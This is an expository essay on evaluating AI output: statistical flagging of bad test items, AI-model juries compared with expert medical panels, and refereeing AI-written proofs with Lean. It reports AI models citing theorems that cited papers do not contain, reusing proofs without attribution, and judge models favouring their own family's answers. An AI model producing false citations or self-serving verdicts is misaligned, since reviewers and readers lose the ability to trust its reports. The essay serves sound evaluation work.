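This chance rises with ability on every question. Models that get one question right should therefore be more likely to get any other question right and to have a higher total score. If a question correlates negatively with the total score or with the other questions, the method flags it for an expert to examine.

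Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine tests, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after reviewers removed the faulty questions.

The 84% is the best result, and it doesn't count flaws that the method missed. If every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, there is no variation to analyse, so the question looks sound. The method can also flag a good question that needs a skill the rest of the test doesn't. It needs results from many models, so it can't find errors in the verdicts of a three-person panel. The clinic could use it to check a large set of questions with known answers before relying on that set to test its reviewers.

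### Panels of AI models

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with panels of AI models. Rouillard and colleagues averaged the scores of three leading models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. This jury scored 3,334 diagnoses on 300 hospital cases, but the researchers could compare its scores with those of expert panels for only 330 of the diagnoses.

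The jury still depended on experts. Two doctors first worked out their own diagnosis for each case, and the models judged how well other diagnoses matched it. The saving came from reusing each expert diagnosis many times. If the doctors' diagnosis had been wrong, the jury would have marked down correct diagnoses for not matching it.

The jury ranked diagnoses in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them about 0.9 to 1.3 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers corrected for this by matching each model's scores to the scores that experts typically gave. They also had a second expert panel rescore 30 of the diagnoses. The correlation with the first panel's diagnosis scores was 0.68 for the jury and 0.40 for the second panel, where 1 means an identical ranking. With only 30 diagnoses, the second panel's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.67.

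So the jury seems useful for comparing many AI systems on cases that experts have already diagnosed. Rouillard and colleagues also used it to find hospital diagnoses worth rechecking. The worse the AI diagnoses scored against the hospital's own, the more likely the expert panel was to disagree with the hospital.

Other models have agreed much less. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small open models label whether each answer to simulated mental-health questions suggested managing symptoms at home, seeing a doctor, or getting lab tests or specialist help. The models' average kappa was 0.118.

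Llama caused most of the low kappa values. It labelled nearly every answer as suggesting both home care and a doctor's visit, and its kappa with each of the other two models, OLMo and Qwen, was close to zero. OLMo and Qwen had a kappa with each other of 0.48 for home care and 0.38 for tests and specialists. Llama and OLMo agreed on 97.6% of the labels for tests and specialists but had a kappa of 0.000, because nearly all those labels were "no".

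These models are far weaker than current ones, so the 0.118 is a poor guide to what a panel of leading models would do. The study still gives a good reason not to rely on a single AI judge. In OLMo's judgments, answers to questions with few details were more likely to recommend seeing a doctor than answers to detailed questions. Qwen's judgments showed the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant.

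Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. Philipp and colleagues tested nine models as judges of the German medical answers, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' majority. They then searched for the combination of models with the highest kappa. The best panel of five scored 0.695, even though they chose it using the same questions they tested it on. Its members probably shared many of their mistakes.

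In the same study, four of five models also rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than models from other families did. Rouillard and colleagues found no such bias in their jury, so the effect seems to depend on the models or the task. A panel can avoid this bias by excluding judges from the same family as the model that wrote the answers.

### Agreement and serious harm

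Gemini 3 Flash came very close to the physicians' own level of agreement. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average kappa was 0.709. Kappa treats every disagreement the same, however much harm it could do, so a similar score is not enough to conclude that the model could replace a physician on the panel.

Suppose experts judge 1,000 answers and find 200 wrong, including ten that are dangerous. Two models each miss 50 of the wrong answers and flag 50 of the right ones, so both agree with the experts on 90% of the answers and have a kappa of 0.69. But one model misses only minor errors, while the other misses all ten dangerous answers. The clinic could safely use only the first model, which it couldn't tell from kappa alone.

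Researchers usually calculate kappa only from answers that both sides judged, so it also leaves out abstentions. Gemini 3 Flash judged all 19,000 answers, including those to the hardest questions, where the physicians abstained most. When a physician admits that she can't judge an answer, the clinic can ask someone else, but it gets no such warning from a model that always gives a verdict. Philipp and colleagues state that their results "do not establish clinical safety".

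Rouillard and colleagues measured serious misses. They took the diagnoses that the first expert panel had scored 1 or 2 out of 5 for safety, and counted a miss if another judge's score was at least three points higher. The jury missed 4.2% and the second expert panel missed 16.7%.

The gap between the two rates is weaker evidence that the jury was more cautious than the experts than it appears, because the human rate is based on very few cases. The second panel rescored only 30 diagnoses, and the first panel had rated only some of those as dangerous. The human rate of 16.7% is probably two misses out of 12, which is compatible with a true rate between 2% and 48%. The jury's 4.2% is about four misses out of 95.

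The jury's strictness also made this kind of miss less likely. If the experts gave a diagnosis a 2, the jury could miss the danger only by giving it a 5, and its models rarely gave a 5 to anything. A judge who scored every diagnosis 3 would have no misses, despite recognising no dangers. The 4.2% comes from the jury's original scores, so the rate after the correction for strictness is unknown. The three models also tended to miss the same cases, and o3 alone did slightly better than the jury, at 3.2%.

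Before using models on its panel, the clinic should therefore test them on dangerous errors separately, such as a tenfold overdose or a missing warning about bleeding. It should mix in sound answers and count the false alarms. If a model catches all of 60 dangerous errors, its miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 5%. The clinic can also include a few questions that can't be answered from the facts supplied, to see whether the model ever declines to judge.

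## Checking AI-written mathematics with referees and proof checkers

Unlike the clinic, mathematicians can sometimes check whether a panel reached the right verdict on an AI answer, because a proof checker such as Lean can test every step of a formal proof. AI systems now write proofs faster than people can read them, so mathematicians have had to use both expert panels and proof checkers.

### First Proof's three rounds

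In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems that the mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems and gave anyone a week to attempt them. Mathematicians then discussed the answers on a message board, with no formal grading. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten, but some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and it was hard to tell how much people had helped the AI systems. OpenAI said it was no longer confident in one of its solutions after experts examined it.

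*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June round, which the organisers ran themselves. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions, and 30 mathematicians met for two days to judge them. Each solution carried an animal name so that the referees didn't know which system had written it. Two or three specialists graded each one as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. An editorial board then chose a single verdict for each.

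A solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor, the organisers told them to imagine a competent colleague fixing it. The error was major if the referee would want to check the colleague's correction. This test is easier to apply than a word like "serious", because referees decide by considering what they would do.

The board rated five solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected the other 19. The editors' summaries describe no solution that one referee would have passed and another failed, which is far better agreement than the intensive-care specialists reached. The rules probably helped, because a correct, comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however badly written, so differences of taste couldn't decide whether it passed. But the referees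 could also ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts weren't fully independent.

A wrong proof cost a system nothing in June, so it always paid to submit one, even though two or three referees then had to read it. In October, the organisers introduced negative scores. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a system that submitted nothing got 0, according to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. Suppose a right proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a system's proof has probability *p* of being right. Its expected score for submitting the proof is

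*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, submitting a proof raises a system's score on average only if *p*, its chance of being right, is more than one half. A system with a 30% chance would lose 0.4 points on average, so it does better to submit nothing. The penalty thus discourages systems from wasting the referees' time. Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined five of the ten problems, which left the referees with five fewer proofs to read. If a wrong proof lost 3 points, a system would need a better than 75% chance of being right to gain from submitting. The penalty doesn't depend on how long the referees take, though, so a subtle error that takes them a day to find loses no more points than an obvious one.

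These are the results of the three rounds, with the October figures from First Proof (2026):

| Round | Entrants | How mathematicians judged | Problems solved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anyone, with or without human help | Informal discussion | At least 6 by all entrants together |
| June | Four AI systems | Four grades | 6 by ProofCouncil, 5 by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, 7 by all four together |
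| October | Five AI systems | Scores from −1 to 1 | 9 by ProofCouncil, 7 by GPT-6 Astra, 10 by all five together |

ProofCouncil, a program built by a team mostly from ETH Zurich, calls several commercial models many times. Adding its results to the others to get a score out of 30 would make little sense, because the February figure combines the successes of many entrants and the pass mark changed between June and October. The problems changed too, with human proofs of at most five pages in February, eight in June and 12 in October. Before the June round, the organisers tried the problems on several leading models, none of which solved any of the ten they used, so that set was hard by design. Ten problems is also a small sample. A system that can solve 70% of such problems would solve nine or more out of ten about 15% of the time.

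Sources disagree on how many problems ProofCouncil answered correctly in June. First Proof's October announcement credits it with two more correct answers than in June, which implies that it had seven then, but Abouzaid and colleagues list six. The difference may be a problem on which ProofCouncil submitted nothing because of errors in OpenAI's service. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gave the June score as "six or seven".

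### What made the proofs hard to referee

Mohammed Abouzaid told Moskowitz that a main finding of the June round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Many of them gave routine steps in meticulous detail, with plenty of citations, but gave little detail on the difficult ones. Some attributed a crucial step to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain it. A referee who checked random steps in such a proof would mostly find sound ones, so it is better to start with the hardest step.

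In one case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. The supposed theorem was practically the statement the model had to prove, so the rest of the proof was trivial. All three referees noticed the false citation, but a reader who didn't look up the paper would have seen a short, tidy proof.

Another of the model's solutions contained a less obvious error. The proof needed a property to hold everywhere, but the result it cited guarantees the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a set of size zero. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. It resembles the shop's returns policy example, where the quote was accurate but left out a condition.

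Missing attribution was also common. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line and reused his labels without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this, but the solution passed because the referees gave most weight to correctness. Attribution also helps referees check a proof, because if they know it adapts an earlier one, they can concentrate on what changed. In October, the referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

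Thirty referees worked for two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions in October cost $36 in total, or $3.60 each.

### Using AI to screen proofs for referees

An AI system can save referees' time by rejecting bad proofs first. ProofCouncil does this with a critic, a model that reads each draft and reports errors to the model writing the proof. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) compared the critic's verdicts with the June referees' verdicts. On one problem, a critic that had seen the earlier drafts accepted seven versions of an incomplete proof. A critic that hadn't seen the earlier drafts rejected all seven, and the referees also found the proof incomplete.

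But on another problem, the critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected, and on a third it repeatedly rejected a proof that they accepted. Schmitt and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5 Pro the wrongly accepted proof again. It flagged the right step but recommended only minor revisions. After it was given the human solution, it recommended major revisions. It agreed with high confidence that the central claim had no proof only after it was given the referees' reports. An AI critic may therefore identify the right step but misjudge how serious the problem is.

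A critic may also misread the question in the same way as the model that wrote the proof. Schmitt and colleagues gave ProofCouncil 30 other problems from researchers and received 21 reviews. No reviewer found a false proof among the claimed solutions, but two said ProofCouncil had correctly solved an easier problem than the one they had set.

Results checked only by an AI verifier are hard to compare with refereed ones. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, a system called Ansatz produced proofs for nine of the ten June problems, and its own verifier accepted all nine. One of these was Guth's problem, on which none of the four refereed systems had made substantial progress. Ansatz may have solved it, but referees need to read the proofs before its nine results can be compared with ProofCouncil's six.

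In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) split the critic's job into two steps. A model first looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in smaller and smaller parts of it, then judges separately whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. They tested this method on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions to research problems. With the false-alarm rate held to 5%, it caught 58% of the invalid solutions, compared with 36% when the same model voted repeatedly on whole proofs.

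The benefit to referees depends on how rare valid proofs are. If *e* is the share of invalid proofs, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the number of proofs that referees have to read for each valid one they receive is

1 + *e*(1 − *c*) / [(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

On FirstProof-Eval, referees would read an average of 2.7 proofs for each valid one without screening, 2.1 with voting and 1.7 with the new method. If only one proof in 100 were valid, the new method would cut the number from 100 to about 45, so referees would still read about 44 bad proofs for every good one. Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models, so stronger models may do better. But the researchers chose the cut-off using the known answers, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

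They also ran the method on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one. Some mistakes are easy to repair, so some of the 11 results may still be true.

### Two announcements about Erdős problems

A correct proof may not be new. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5 model had solved open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It retracted the announcement after an expert found that the solutions were already in the literature. Checking the proofs line by line would not have exposed the mistake, which was the claim that the problems were open. A problem may be listed as "open" only because the person who keeps the list doesn't know of a solution.

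OpenAI was more careful with its next major Erdős result. It concerned the unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this. Nine mathematicians checked the result before OpenAI announced it on 20 May 2026. Specialists can check the proof and are also most likely to know whether someone has already published it.

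Novelty is often a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI solution can repeat a published proof or combine known techniques in a way that counts as real research, and that it can be hard to say where a given solution falls. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026, found new constructions but also adaptations of earlier work that needed clearer acknowledgement. Its verdicts on novelty rest on incomplete literature searches, so experts still need to review them.

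### What Lean checks

To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes a theorem's statement and proof in a programming language. Lean checks every step, so the writer can't skip one by appealing to "standard arguments". But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and this makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody could prove it, so the mistake would be discovered.

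A mistake in the Lean statement of a theorem is more dangerous if it makes the theorem easier to prove. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the Lean version used "numbers" instead of "primes", it would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

Comparing a formal statement with the original can take a minute or many days. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. The Lean code reportedly runs to about 17 million lines, but a reader who wants to know what it proves needs to read only the statement and its definitions. These are short because Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, already defines the function that the hypothesis is about. By contrast, when the company Axiom formalised the classification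 of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, the definitions essential to the statement took about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena post says that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and that the best evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would often make such a theorem false, but the proof wouldn't expose a definition that made the theorem too easy.

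Someone other than the proof's author should also run the code and check it for added axioms and for the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap in the proof. Running the code can require a powerful computer. The Xena author's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. Lean itself has also had a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that could make it accept a false proof.

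A paper and its Lean code may contain different proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement accurately expresses the theorem, the theorem is true even if the two proofs differ. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument can't rely on a Lean check of a different one. Whether the formal statement is accurate is also disputed, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

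Some of this trouble goes away if people settle the formal statement before any AI system attempts a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom's test works this way. It contains 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and a system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Once someone has checked the 68 statements, Lean can check any number of attempts without a referee. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

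### From ten proofs to 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presented ten results on long-standing open problems. At the June referees' rate of a day and a half per proof, checking them would take about 15 days of expert time. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Checking those at the same rate would take about 1,100 days, or more than seven weeks for 30 referees, and many of the manuscripts may be harder to read than First Proof's short solutions.

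OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts covered 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved another 27% in special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

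About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three with the sign error did not. A proof checker is very good at catching such errors, because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before. The sample is small, but it suggests that referees should look first at the manuscripts without code.

The manuscripts with code also need checking. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume it did. For the remaining 250 or so theorems, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the paper's. The Xena author expected the statements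 to match, but by mid-November nobody had compared them systematically.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution". They argue that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising it, and that a flood of manuscripts uses up the attention this requires. They are right that Lean can't supply understanding, and that the 1,100 days of refereeing would take time from other work. But their argument is weaker as a reason to doubt the results. Comparing a short formal statement with a paper takes far less attention than refereeing the proof, so Lean code leaves mathematicians more time for the papers they want to understand.

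### What carries over to medicine and law

Much of First Proof's method would also work in a clinic or a law firm. Reviewers there can score correctness, clarity and attribution separately. The clinic's panel can also use the test for minor revisions, choosing "correct first" if a doctor would let a colleague correct the answer without seeing it again, and otherwise asking for the answer to come back to the panel. A lawyer can look for the pattern that the June referees noticed. If a brief cites six cases for the definition of negligence but none for the point that decides the dispute, the lawyer should check that point first.

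A proof checker is much harder to transfer to medicine or law. A theorem that follows from its axioms always will, for every reader, but advice about aspirin depends on the patient, and the national recommendation changed in 2022. A legal argument can be sound in one state and fail in another. The axioms of mathematics are also fixed and public, whereas doctors disagree about how much weight a trial deserves, and courts disagree about what a statute means. A patient who needs an answer this week also can't wait years for it, as a mathematician can with a doubtful proof.

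Some rules in medicine and law are precise enough for a program to check, such as a maximum dose per kilogram or a filing deadline. But someone has to translate the rule into code, and they can mistranslate it, as they can when stating a theorem in Lean. Suppose a court allows ten working days for a reply and a law firm's program counts ten calendar days. The program will still produce a date, with no sign of the error, whereas a mathematician who misstates a theorem may notice because it can't be proved.
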